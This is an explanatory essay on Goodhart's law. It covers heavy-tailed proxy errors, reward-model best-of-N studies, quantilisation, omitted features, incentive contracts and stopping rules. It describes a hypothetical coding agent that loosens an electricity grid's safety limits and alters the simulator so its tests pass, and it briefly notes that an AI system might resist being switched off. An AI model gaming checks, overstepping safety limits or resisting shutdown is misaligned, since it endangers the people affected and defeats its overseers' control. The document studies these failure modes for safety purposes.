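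Selection succeeds if the ratio P(ξ > t + 1) / P(ξ > t) approaches 0 as t grows, meaning that an error ξ above t becomes less and less likely to also exceed t + 1. Stricter selection then raises the average goal value without limit, for any goal G that has a finite average and no upper bound. Normal errors meet this condition, but Laplace errors don't because their ratio stays constant.

The failure that Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic" is no worse than picking at random. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, a forum post with proofs, shows that the result can't be worse than that when the error is independent of G. Among options with the same error x, M exceeds t exactly when G exceeds t − x, and the average of G above any cut-off is at least its overall average. Since this holds for every x, it holds for all the options together.

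*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines the correlation between the measure M and the goal G among the top scorers. If both G and the error follow power laws and G has the heavier tail, the correlation approaches 1 and the measure improves as selection gets stricter. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation turns negative. The runners with heavy-tailed errors illustrate this second case. To pass a threshold of 100, an ordinary runner needs an error above 100. Such errors average about 150, so the average M is also about 150. A strong runner needs an error above 90. These average about 135, which gives an average M of about 145. The ordinary runners who pass therefore score higher on average than the strong runners who pass.

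El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical results suggest that, for a bounded goal with log-normal errors, the goal rises, falls and then rises again to a new high. They have not proved this, and they warn that the computations may be unreliable. Even if the second rise is real, it can't last, because log-normal errors are subexponential and so the theorem of Kwa and colleagues applies.

### When errors depend on the goal

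All of this assumes that the error is independent of the goal, which Kwa and colleagues concede seems false in practice. Weak options often have larger errors than good ones. For example, a judge has less to misread in a careful answer than in a careless one, which may look very bad or, by luck, very good.

Suppose the strong runners have normal errors with a standard deviation of 5, as before, but the ordinary runners' errors have a standard deviation of 10. The average G of runners scoring above 10 is 7.6. Above 20 it is 5, no better than a random pick, and above 30 it is 0.2. Very high scores come from the group with the wider errors, even though neither group's errors have heavy tails. Gui and colleagues prove that when the spread of normal errors varies with the goal, and a single value of the goal has the widest errors, extreme selection leads to that value.

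*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly how many candidates it takes before the wrong ones catch up:

n* = exp[(difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

For the runners this is e², or about 7. The formula uses an approximation that is inaccurate for so few candidates. The two groups are equally common above a score of 20, which only about 1 in 44 runners reach.

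Reducing the errors of the best options can even do harm if middling options keep large errors. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the goal G is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when G lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Very high scores then nearly always come from middling options with large errors. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the average G as 0, but it should be 1, because the middling options that reach very high scores mostly have G close to 1. With either limit, stronger selection eventually stops raising the average G, whereas if every option had the larger error, the average would rise without limit.

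The result of selecting on a proxy can be arbitrarily bad. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the errors average zero and have the same standard deviation at every level of the goal, but have heavier tails at lower levels. As selection becomes stricter, the average value of the goal falls towards minus infinity. Checking the average and standard deviation of the errors at each level would not reveal the problem.

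El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes shift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure is the user's satisfaction as predicted by a model that underestimates this shift. Across 100,000 versions of the system, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with true satisfaction. Yet the version that scored highest on the measure had a true satisfaction of 986, while the best version had 56,539. They don't regard such a simple simulation as compelling evidence about real systems, but it does produce heavy-tailed errors that weren't built in.

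### Benign, weak and strong effects

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify the outcomes without assuming independence. They ask what happens to the goal, and to its correlation with the measure, among options with M above a rising threshold:

| Effect | Correlation among the selected | Average goal among the selected |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
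| Benign | Approaches zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Any | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Any | Approaches its minimum |

The first example in this section, with a normal goal and normal errors, is benign. The example of the runners with heavy-tailed errors is a weak case because their average G returns to 5. El-Mhamdi and Hoang would call the same case strong, because in their 2024 paper they use "strong" to mean a negative correlation among the top scorers, not to describe the level of the goal.

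For a normal goal and error, write a for the variance of G, b for the variance of ξ and c for their covariance, which is positive if the two tend to rise together. Since M = G + ξ, the covariance of G with M is a + c and the variance of M is a + b + 2c. The average goal above a high threshold m is therefore approximately

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c) × m.

The goal has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c. The goal rises with the measure when the slope of the goal on the measure is positive, which is the case whenever a + c is positive. Majka and El-Mhamdi state this result for a greater than b. That condition is sufficient because c can't be lower than −√(ab), which is above −a when a is greater than b. But the slope can also be positive when the error varies more than the goal. For example, it is 0.2 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = 0.

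With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the slope is −0.25, and the goal falls without limit as M rises. So the paper's claim that dependence does not change the kind of effect in the light-tailed case holds only if a + c is positive. A check before any selection would reveal this failure and rule out the measure, because the correlation between M and G is already −0.35.

The problem is harder to detect in advance in the heavy-tailed example. G follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1, and the error tends to be larger when G is smaller. In the simplest version, the error is 1 plus an exponential quantity with an average of 1/G, so an option with a G of 0.01 has an average error of 101. High scores come from options that are almost worthless, and the average G among options scoring above a threshold m is about 1/m. This is a strong effect because the average approaches zero, the lowest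 value G can take, as m rises.

Majka and El-Mhamdi find, surprisingly, that when the error has a lighter tail, the average goal falls faster as the threshold on the measure rises. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x² instead of 1/x, the average goal among options that measure above m is about 1/m² instead of 1/m. But fewer options pass the same threshold when the tail is lighter. The difference disappears for a fixed share of options, since keeping the top 1 in 1,000 gives an average goal of about 0.001 in both cases.

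### The tails of real reward models

Kwa and colleagues prove that the usual KL penalty, which discourages a chatbot from moving away from its base policy during training, fails to protect the goal if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the error exceeds x with a probability of 1/x³. A chatbot could raise the probability of errors above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. Its average score would rise by 1.5, but its KL divergence from the base policy would be only about 0.002, while the χ² divergence would be about 10,000. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the chatbot's answers would be no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, and the goal is itself light-tailed with no upper bound, loosening the KL penalty makes the goal rise without limit.

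To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They scored 30,000 strings of random text with each, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores of the chatbot's texts were roughly normal, but Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text reached only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the chatbot's usual output. These results are consistent with light tails, but they describe the tail of the measure M, not of the error ξ. Gao and colleagues had earlier found that optimising against small reward models eventually lowers the goal. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors in that study depended on the goal.

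More recent measurements support that suspicion. Gui and colleagues studied *best-of-N* selection, in which a system generates N answers and returns the one a reward model scores highest. They tested 13 reward models on five sets of questions, using public data from 2024 with 32 answers to each question that a computer can mark as right or wrong. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and question set, the answers in the top eighth by score were right more often than average. In the other six, all on programming tasks, they were right less often than average.

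| Reward model, on programming tasks | Best N | Fall in share of correct answers by N = 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 points |

If the best N is 1, a single random answer is better than one the reward model picks from any larger number of answers. One of the models that failed is a Starling model with 7 billion parameters, although Kwa and colleagues had found nothing alarming in the scores that a model of this kind gave to ordinary text.

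The shape of the scores was also a poor warning sign across the whole data set. Gui and colleagues tried to predict where a limit on N would help, and tested each prediction on questions they had set aside. When they ranked cases by the spread of the highest scores, a real problem came above a harmless case only 36 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. Ranking by how often the top-scoring answers were right raised this to 98 per cent, and ranking by a standard accuracy figure for the whole range of answers gave 97 per cent. So in these data, a measure that failed at the top was usually poor lower down as well.

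*Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the scores alone to adjust how aggressively to select. It estimates the tail separately for each question with the Hill estimator, a standard formula that uses only the highest few values, because including too many ordinary values biases the result. This approach needs no marked answers, so it can be used where nobody can mark them. Gui and colleagues lacked the data to compare it with their own method, but their findings give reason to doubt that scores alone are enough.

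### Choosing at random from the top

If very high scores may be mostly error, one alternative to choosing the highest is *quantilisation*, which means picking at random from the top fraction q of options in some familiar reference distribution. With q = 1%, the coach picks at random from the top 1 per cent of runners by M.

Choosing at random from the top fraction q of the reference distribution, ranked by M, makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it was before, so the expected harm can't grow by more than that factor. This limit holds for any tail of the error and any dependence between error and goal. If one ordinary plan in a million would be disastrous, a random choice from the top 1 per cent picks a disastrous one with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000. Taking the plan with the highest M has no such limit, because that plan may be a disastrous one.

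Best-of-N selection has a similar guarantee, since it makes no option more than N times as likely. For the same factor of 100, a random pick from the top 1 per cent of a normal distribution scores 2.67 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 100 scores 2.51. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) also shows that if the chance of a score above x falls like exp(−x^θ), the score best-of-N can reach grows at most in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ). Going from 100 to 10,000 candidates doubles log N, which multiplies this bound by 1.4 when θ is 2, as for normal scores, and by 4 when θ is ½. The bound applies to the measure, M, and does not guarantee anything about the goal, G.

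The effect of quantilisation on the average goal depends on the tails. With a normal goal and normal errors, stopping at the top 1 per cent instead of the top 1 in a million lowers the average goal from 3.50 to 1.88. With the heavy-tailed runners, stopping at the top 26 per cent instead of the top 0.003 per cent raises it from 5.8 to 9.6. So the decision-maker needs some idea of the tails to choose q well.

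El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for power-law errors and a bounded goal. The fraction of options kept should be at least √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between M and G. This minimum is almost half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14 per cent at 0.99. Keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule is an approximation for small errors and can be much too strict for large ones. For the heavy-tailed runners, it would leave no room for selection, even though keeping the top quarter nearly doubles the average goal.

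A better approach is to look for the peak directly by scoring a sample of options on the goal itself. Gui and colleagues did this with half of each data set and applied the resulting limit on N to the other half. In the six combinations with bad top scores, the limit raised the share of correct answers by about 9 percentage points compared with always taking the highest-scoring of 32 answers. A softer rule that favors high-ranking answers without always choosing the first did about as well.

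*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, so developers need a limit on optimisation as a matter of principle. It also argues that a strong effect is the plausible default. Gui and colleagues' results give little support for that second claim at moderate optimisation pressure, since 59 of 65 combinations showed no such problem, but they cover only questions with checkable answers and at most 32 candidates.

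Maier and colleagues are right about the breaking point at pressures beyond those anyone has tested. If the reward model goes wrong only in the top 1 in 10,000 answers, the errors can change the average result of best-of-32 by at most 0.3 per cent of the goal's range, which no ordinary test would detect. But they can change the average result of best-of-10,000 by up to 63 per cent of that range.

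## When the measure omits part of the goal

A measure can be free of random error and still leave out something that matters. A coach who judges training plans only by how fast the runners become ignores their health. If the goal is speed plus health, G = x + y, and the measure is speed alone, M = x, then the discrepancy ξ is −y. Unlike random error, this discrepancy doesn't average out over many runners, and a plan that makes runners faster but less healthy raises both the measure and the discrepancy.

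### Why omitted features fall to their floor

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who gives a machine a proxy to maximise. The state of the world is a list of features, and the person wants more of each. The proxy rises with some of these features and omits the rest. Increasing any feature uses up more of a shared budget, and each feature has a *floor*, the lowest value it can take. The machine moves between states within the budget until the proxy is as high as possible.

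Suppose the machine has maximized the proxy but some omitted feature is still above its floor. Lowering that feature slightly frees some of the budget without changing the proxy, which doesn't include the feature. Using the freed budget on a measured feature then raises the proxy, so the proxy was not at its maximum after all. Therefore, when the proxy is at its maximum, every omitted feature must be at its floor.

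The proof holds whichever features the designer leaves out, even if it is only one. It depends on the features competing, so that lowering an omitted feature frees something that can be used to raise a measured one. The machine must also be able to make such exchanges and keep making them until none remain. The result describes where the process ends but not how long it takes.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the goal is the sum of the four. Because users' attention is finite, the squares of the four features can add up to at most 100. Suppose no feature can fall below zero, and the system starts with 1 point each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, so the goal starts at 16. The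 proxy is revenue plus engagement, and the system raises it by shifting attention evenly from the other two features to these two. At first this also raises the goal, which peaks at 20 when all four features stand at 5. Raising the proxy further lowers the goal, which falls to 14.1 when revenue and engagement reach 7.07 each and the other two reach zero.

### When a feature at its floor makes things worse

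Gains in the measured features may outweigh the harm of an omitted feature falling to its minimum. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth therefore splits the argument into two premises. The first is that maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for their model. The second is that a state with all of them at their minimum is bad, which needs a separate defence.

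Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rely on a condition called *compactness*. For any level of the goal, the set of states that reach at least that level within the budget, ignoring the floors, must be closed (it includes its boundary) and bounded (it doesn't extend forever in any direction). Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually exceed the budget or push the goal below the chosen level. They prove that compactness holds exactly when every fixed proxy that omits a feature can lead to an arbitrarily bad outcome if that feature's floor is low enough.

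Neth tests the condition on an example with two features, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). The goal is x + y, the proxy is x, both floors are zero, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of a feature uses twice as much of the budget as the one before. The best state within the budget of 20 divides it equally, so x and y are both log₂10, or about 3.32, and the goal, x + y, is about 6.644. Maximising the proxy pushes y down to 0, which still uses 1 unit of the budget and leaves 19 for x, so x is log₂19 and the goal falls to about 4.248.

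Compactness holds here, but whether the proxy does harm depends on the starting point. A world that starts at (3, 3) has a goal value of 6 and ends up worse off, while one that starts at (2, 2) has a value of 4 and ends up slightly better off. Neth concludes that compactness is too weak a condition to explain proxy failure. It guarantees harm only if the floor is low enough, and here the floor of zero keeps the world at (2, 2) from losing value. If y could fall to −1, the proxy's best state would be worth only 3.29, and both worlds would end up worse off.

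Neth also considers compactness too strong, because it excludes any goal whose value can't fall below some fixed number. If that number is zero, for example, then every state that satisfies the budget has a value of at least zero, and the set of these states is unbounded because their features can be arbitrarily low. Yet such a goal can suffer from the same proxy failure. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the value of a world that starts at (3, 3) still falls from 0.998 to 0.986.

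This second criticism is fair if the question is when a proxy makes things worse than before. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when the harm is unlimited, and harm to a goal with a lowest possible value is always limited.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state that is best for the goal has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so the resulting state can't be best for the goal. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and reducing it to that minimum would leave the world worse off than at the start, whatever happened to the other features. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must leave the world worse off than at the start.

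Neth measures the damage in two corresponding ways. *Ideal proxy loss* is the best attainable goal value minus the value at the proxy's best state, and *actual proxy loss* is the starting value minus the value at the proxy's best state. For the two starts in the example:

| Start | Goal at start | Goal at proxy's best state | Best attainable goal | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
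| (3, 3) | 6 | 4.248 | 6.644 | 2.396 | 1.752 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 4.248 | 6.644 | 2.396 | −0.248 |

Minimal Balance holds for both starts, but Actual Balance holds only for (3, 3). This is because (3, 3) leaves only 4 of the budget's 20 units unused, while (2, 2) leaves 12. A crude measure is more likely to help where many resources are unused than where people have already put most of them to good use.

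According to Neth, measuring and maximising the full goal is better than maximising the proxy if it costs less than the ideal loss. But a decision-maker can also do nothing and stay at (3, 3), which has a value of 6. If measuring the full goal costs 2, the net result is 4.644, which is better than the proxy's 4.248 but worse than doing nothing. Measuring the full goal is better than doing nothing only if it costs less than 0.644.

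Actual Balance is sufficient for a loss, but not necessary. Suppose three features with floors of zero share the budget x + y + z ≤ 12, the proxy is x, and the goal is x + 4√(y + z), so that y and z can replace each other. The start (4, 4, 4) is worth 15.3 and the proxy's best state (12, 0, 0) is worth 12, so maximizing the proxy causes a loss. Yet Actual Balance fails, because (8, 4, 0) and (8, 0, 4) each have one omitted feature at its floor and are worth 16, more than the start. A weaker premise would be enough for Neth's argument, namely that every state with *all* the omitted features at their floors is worse than the start.

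Neth concludes that decision procedures which maximise a fixed measure, including cost–benefit analysis, often defeat themselves in the long run. This follows only where the decision-maker can keep moving resources from omitted features to measured ones. A ministry that uses cost–benefit analysis to choose among three road schemes can choose badly, but it can't reduce an omitted feature below its lowest level among the three schemes.

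### When leaving a feature out does no harm

Leaving a feature out of the measure is harmless if it doesn't compete with the measured features. Suppose a running club's members care about speed and about well-lit streets for evening runs, and the council pays for the lights. A coach rewarded only for speed can't make anyone faster by switching off the lights, because the money saved would not go to the club. The coach also has no reason to protect the lights, so they can still fail through neglect.

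Omitting a feature is also harmless if whatever raises the measured feature raises the omitted one too. Long group runs may build endurance, which the coach measures, and friendships, which nobody measures. The proof assumes that the machine can free up resources by lowering an omitted feature and use them elsewhere, but the friendships take no resources beyond those already used for the runs. This protection lasts only while group runs remain the best way to build endurance. If solitary treadmill sessions turn out to work better, the coach will switch to them and the friendships will suffer.

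Even when features do compete, a high enough floor can keep the outcome acceptable. In Neth's example, different floors for y give these results when the machine maximises x:

| Floor for y | Final x | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| 3 | 3.58 | 6.58 |

A world that starts at (3, 3) ends up no better or worse off with a floor of 2, and better off with a floor of 3. A decision-maker can sometimes create a floor by setting a minimum standard for y. This requires less measurement than including y in the target, because an inspector only has to check whether y meets the standard, not by how much y exceeds it. But someone has to know enough about the goal to set the standard well.

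Finally, an omitted feature may matter too little for its loss to be important. Neth gives an example with a budget x + y ≤ 5, a goal x + 2y and a proxy y. Moving one unit of budget from x to y lowers the goal by 1 point and raises it by 2, so the proxy and the goal have the same best state. How little a feature must matter depends on the standard the result must meet. With the budget 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and a goal of x + wy, maximising x gives the best possible result only if w is at most 1/19. The result is no worse than a start at (3, 3) if w is at most about 0.42, and no worse than a start at (2, 2) if w is at most about 1.12.

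### Paying for the part that can be measured

Employers face the same problem when they can measure only some parts of a job, because all the parts share the worker's limited time and attention. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, ask how large a bonus the employer should attach to the measured part. Baker's angle between measure and goal describes how well a bonus directs effort. Holmström and Milgrom's model adds that doing one task can make another harder or easier for the worker.

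Suppose the worker would do some of each task without a bonus, and luck plays no part in the results. The best bonus for each unit of measured work is then

b = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of one more unit of measured and unmeasured work, and d is the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The bonus should therefore equal the value of the extra measured work minus the value of what it displaces. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 4 and the worker drops half a unit, the best bonus is 3 − 4 × ½ = 1. If the worker drops three-quarters of a unit, it is zero, even though the measured work is valuable and the employer can measure it perfectly. But if the two tasks support each other and the worker does half a unit *more* of the unmeasured work, the best bonus rises to 5.

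In an extreme case, a homeowner hires a builder for a renovation and can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the builder takes care and gives good advice. Holmström and Milgrom assume that the job is worthless without some of this care, that an hour of one task is as tiring as an hour of the other, and that the builder is willing to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed fee. Any bonus for speed makes the builder spend all those hours on working faster, and the job becomes worthless. With a fixed fee, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the owner's wishes. The fixed fee is therefore best, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

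This could explain why contracts for commercial buildings often reward timely completion while those for home renovation rarely do, since commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Holmström and Milgrom concede another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void the deadline.

Their evidence from fast food is more convincing because it compares very similar restaurants. Chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 per cent of their outlets and franchised the rest. Franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the remainder, while managers of company-owned outlets typically received no explicit bonus for sales or profit. In the model, a franchisee can safely have strong incentives to sell because they own the outlet and lose money if its long-term value falls. A salaried manager with the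 same incentives would have little reason to protect that value.

Employers can also stop tasks from competing for a worker's time by giving them to different people. Holmström and Milgrom show that employers do best to group the easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, then pay strong incentives only in the first. For example, if one worker makes the goods and another maintains the machines, a bonus for output no longer takes time away from maintenance, though the first worker may still treat the machines roughly.

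In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) concluded after 25 years of work on incentives that strong financial incentives inside firms can be very dysfunctional, and that it is sometimes best not to pay for performance at all. He cites the bank Wells Fargo, where bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Those accounts also corrupted the measure itself, so the case involves more than neglect of an unmeasured task.

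### When maximising a proxy is the best choice

In *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019), Stuart Armstrong argues that ignoring part of what might matter can be the right decision under uncertainty. In his example, a robot stands between a left square and a right square. The true reward is either one point for each turn on the left or one point for each turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to the left and 49.9 per cent to the right, and it cannot learn more.

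The robot's best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which gives an expected 0.501 points a turn. Staying on the right gives 0.499, and going back and forth wastes turns in the middle. A tiny difference in probability therefore leaves someone who wants the right-hand reward with nothing, which looks unfair. Armstrong points out that this person would have agreed to the policy before learning the probabilities, if each reward was equally likely to come out ahead. The robot would then have had a 50% chance of staying on the right, which is better for them on average than having it keep crossing the middle.

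According to Armstrong, we fear such policies because we know things about our goals that the example leaves out. For omitted features, the most important of these is that our goals have diminishing returns. Suppose that after n turns on a square, the next turn there is worth only 1/(ln n + 1) points. After 1,000 turns on the left, one more has an expected value of about 0.06, compared with about 0.5 for a first turn on the right. The best policy now keeps returning to both squares. We fear a world with twice as much friendship and no fun because we don't think the extra friendship would make up for the lost fun.

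Armstrong's argument bears on Neth's second premise, Minimal Balance, which says that it is bad to have all the omitted features at their floors. Suppose a decision-maker assigns a probability of 50.1 per cent to happiness being all that matters and 49.9 per cent to beauty being all that matters. The expected goal is 0.501x + 0.499y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. If a unit of either always costs the same, the best choice puts everything into happiness, so Minimal Balance fails. With the same beliefs but Neth's budget, where each unit costs twice as much as the last, the best choice is about 3.325 units of happiness and 3.319 of beauty, so Minimal Balance holds. Minimal Balance depends heavily on diminishing returns or rising costs, and anyone who relies on it should have a reason to expect one or the other.

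The argument is a weaker defence of proxies that omit a feature, because Armstrong's robot considers both rewards and gives each some weight, whereas the proxies in Neth's model give the omitted feature none. Armstrong says that the true goal must be among the possibilities considered and must not have too low a probability. He expects this to be the hardest condition to ensure, because people tend to write proxies that are too simple. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, commented on the essay that the robot can't learn which reward is correct. If it could, he said, committing to the likelier one would almost always be worse than finding out, and Armstrong agreed.

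Uncertainty about which reward is correct does less damage when a compromise is available. Suppose the robot could stand on a square worth 0.7 points under the left-hand reward and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its expected score there would be 0.60 points a turn, compared with 0.501 on the left. It would therefore choose that square, which earns points whichever reward is correct.

### Changing the proxy

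Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main remedy is to change the proxy as the world changes. They define a feature's *sensitivity* as the amount the goal would gain from one more unit of budget spent on that feature. In the content example, scarcer features have higher sensitivity. Revenue and engagement start with only 1 point each, so the proxy should at first consist of those two. Once all four features reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the person should stop the system.

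A person can provably reach the best state by always choosing the most and least sensitive features as the proxy and holding the others constant. In the example, the system could first trade diversity for revenue until both were at 5, then trade well-being for engagement until those were also at 5. This would raise the goal from 16 to 18 and then to 20.

Neth objects that the person would have to know the sensitivity of every feature, which means measuring the true goal. Anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. Holding the remaining features constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them. This is a strong objection to the proof as a practical method, but a weaker one to the general idea. A city might survey well-being once a year and count clicks every minute, then use the survey results to revise the click measure. The city would still miss any feature that neither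 measure includes.

If other features aren't guaranteed to stay constant, the remedy works only if the system is also *efficient*, meaning that it lowers omitted features only as much as it must to raise measured ones. A wasteful system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a negligible gain in revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the person must guard against the worst such system, the best choice is to switch it off immediately. Even with an efficient system, the person has to revise the proxy often enough that the world doesn't change too much between revisions.

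### Stopping when things get worse

Neth suggests "chill optimization", in which the decision-maker maximises the best available proxy and stops when the true goal starts to fall. This requires less knowledge than the early-stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, because the decision-maker has to know only whether the goal is rising or falling, rather than a bound on the angle between the proxy and the goal.

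Suppose the machine in Neth's example uses up the spare budget before it reduces beauty. From (3, 3), it first raises happiness to 3.58, which brings the goal to 6.58. Raising happiness further reduces beauty, and the goal falls. From (2, 2), the goal peaks at 6, with happiness at 4. Stopping at the peak therefore gives a gain of 0.58 from (3, 3) and 2 from (2, 2). A machine that never stops ends with a loss of 1.75 from (3, 3) and a gain of 0.25 from (2, 2).

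A delay can cancel the benefit. If the decision-maker who started at (3, 3) notices the fall only once beauty has dropped to 2, the goal is back at its starting value of 6. If beauty has dropped to 1, the goal is 5.17, which is worse than the start. From (2, 2), the same delay would still leave a gain. So the rule allows the least delay when the starting position is good, which is also when the proxy can do the most harm.

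Neth accepts that it can be hard to tell whether progress on the true goal is falling, especially if the effects take time to appear, and even harder to tell why. People in a city might blame a useful policy for a drop in well-being during a recession, or fail to notice a harmful policy because well-being is rising in a boom. The decision-maker must also be able to stop pursuing the measure, but laws or institutions may keep a failing target in place, and an AI system might resist being switched off.

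### Limiting what the system can do

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proposes limiting the capability of AI systems whose reward depends only on outcomes, instead of correcting the proxy. The paper defines catastrophe by comparing two kinds of system. A system that acts without knowing anything about the world or the designer's wishes will usually do little good or harm, like an untrained robot that falls over. A highly capable system that maximises an arbitrary reward may rearrange the world completely, and almost any such rearrangement would be terrible for people. A result counts as catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between what these two systems would typically produce.

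In one example, a coding agent runs the software for an electricity grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. The proxy omits the grid's margin of safety, which a less capable agent would not have managed to remove.

They prove a lower limit on how much information about the designer's wishes a proxy must contain if a fully capable system is to stay above the threshold:

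bits ≥ (1/p) × [V log₂(V/v) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − v))].

Here V is the safety threshold, v is the value of maximising an arbitrary reward (plus half its standard deviation), and p is the highest probability, across all outcomes, that a capable system aiming for an outcome would achieve it. When p is small, the designer must identify many good outcomes because the first ones may turn out to be unattainable.

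If V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the limit is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes, which is smaller than many photo files. The limit becomes prohibitive only under more extreme assumptions. For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suppose that describing a single outcome might take terabytes, and that a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

Marklund and colleagues also assume that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. Real preferences are much more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will probably dislike a similar one. They extend the proof to groups of outcomes with the same value, and argue that grouping may not help much if the outcomes in each group are either all attainable or all unattainable. But a broad group such as "the power stays on" should be far easier to attain than one exact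 sequence of events, which would make p larger and the limit lower. The theorem is therefore a strong argument against a proxy that must score each outcome separately, but a weaker one against a proxy that captures general patterns in what people want.

Their remedy rests on a result they call Goldilocks' Law. It applies to a system that is penalised for moving away from the best policies available to someone who knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. If some of these policies would in fact turn out better than others, then for any amount of information, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure that improve on the starting point. The result doesn't guarantee that the designer's own proxy is suitable or that the gain will be large.

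Neth's example shows why the right limit on capability is hard to choose. Suppose the machine again uses up the spare budget first, but can raise happiness only by a limited amount. If the world starts at (3, 3), any limit below 1 unit leaves it better off, and the best limit is 0.58. If it starts at (2, 2), every limit leaves it better off, and the best is 2. A designer who chose 2 because it worked well from (2, 2) would cause the full loss of 1.75 in a world that starts at (3, 3). Unlike a stopping rule, a limit on capability can prevent harm that nobody would notice in time, but the designer has to choose it before seeing any results.

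## Whether raising the measure raises the goal

Floors and limits protect what a measure leaves out, but using them makes sense only if raising the measure does some good. A slow resting pulse, for example, can help a coach choose runners, but slowing it with a drug doesn't improve their endurance.

The result of raising a measure depends on what connects it to the goal:

- *The measure lies on the path to the goal.* Running further each week builds endurance, so a coach who gets people to run further will improve their marathons.
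- *The measure and the goal share a cause.* The keenest members of a running club may train the most and also buy the most expensive shoes. Shoe prices then predict race times, but buying expensive shoes for everyone would make hardly anyone faster.
- *The intervention also reaches the goal by another path.* Losing weight makes a runner faster uphill, but someone who loses it by skipping meals also loses strength.

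In the simplest case,

change in G = b × (change in M) + c,

where b is what one unit of the measure itself does for the goal, and c is what the intervention does to the goal by other paths. For the shoes, b is about zero. For weight, suppose each kilogram lost takes 20 seconds off a hill race. A runner who loses 2 kilograms on a sensible diet gains 40 seconds. One who loses them by skipping meals gains the same 40 seconds but gives up 60 through weaker muscles, and finishes 20 seconds slower. The bathroom scales show the same reading for both runners. Because c depends on the intervention, a measure that is a sound target for one intervention can be a bad one for the next.

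### Irregular heartbeats

Medical researchers can test these patterns directly by assigning treatments at random and counting deaths. Many trials instead measure a *surrogate endpoint*, a quantity such as blood pressure that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive.

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts often produce extra beats. Some drugs suppress these beats, but in the 1980s nobody knew whether suppressing them prevented deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) enrolled patients with at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. Doctors first gave each patient one or more of three drugs. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients, and the investigators randomly assigned only those patients to an active drug or a placebo. So the treatment had already improved the measure in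 every patient they compared.

After an average of 10 months, they stopped the part of the trial that used two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. Their *Preliminary report* (1989) gives these results:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Death from arrhythmia, or non-fatal cardiac arrest | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
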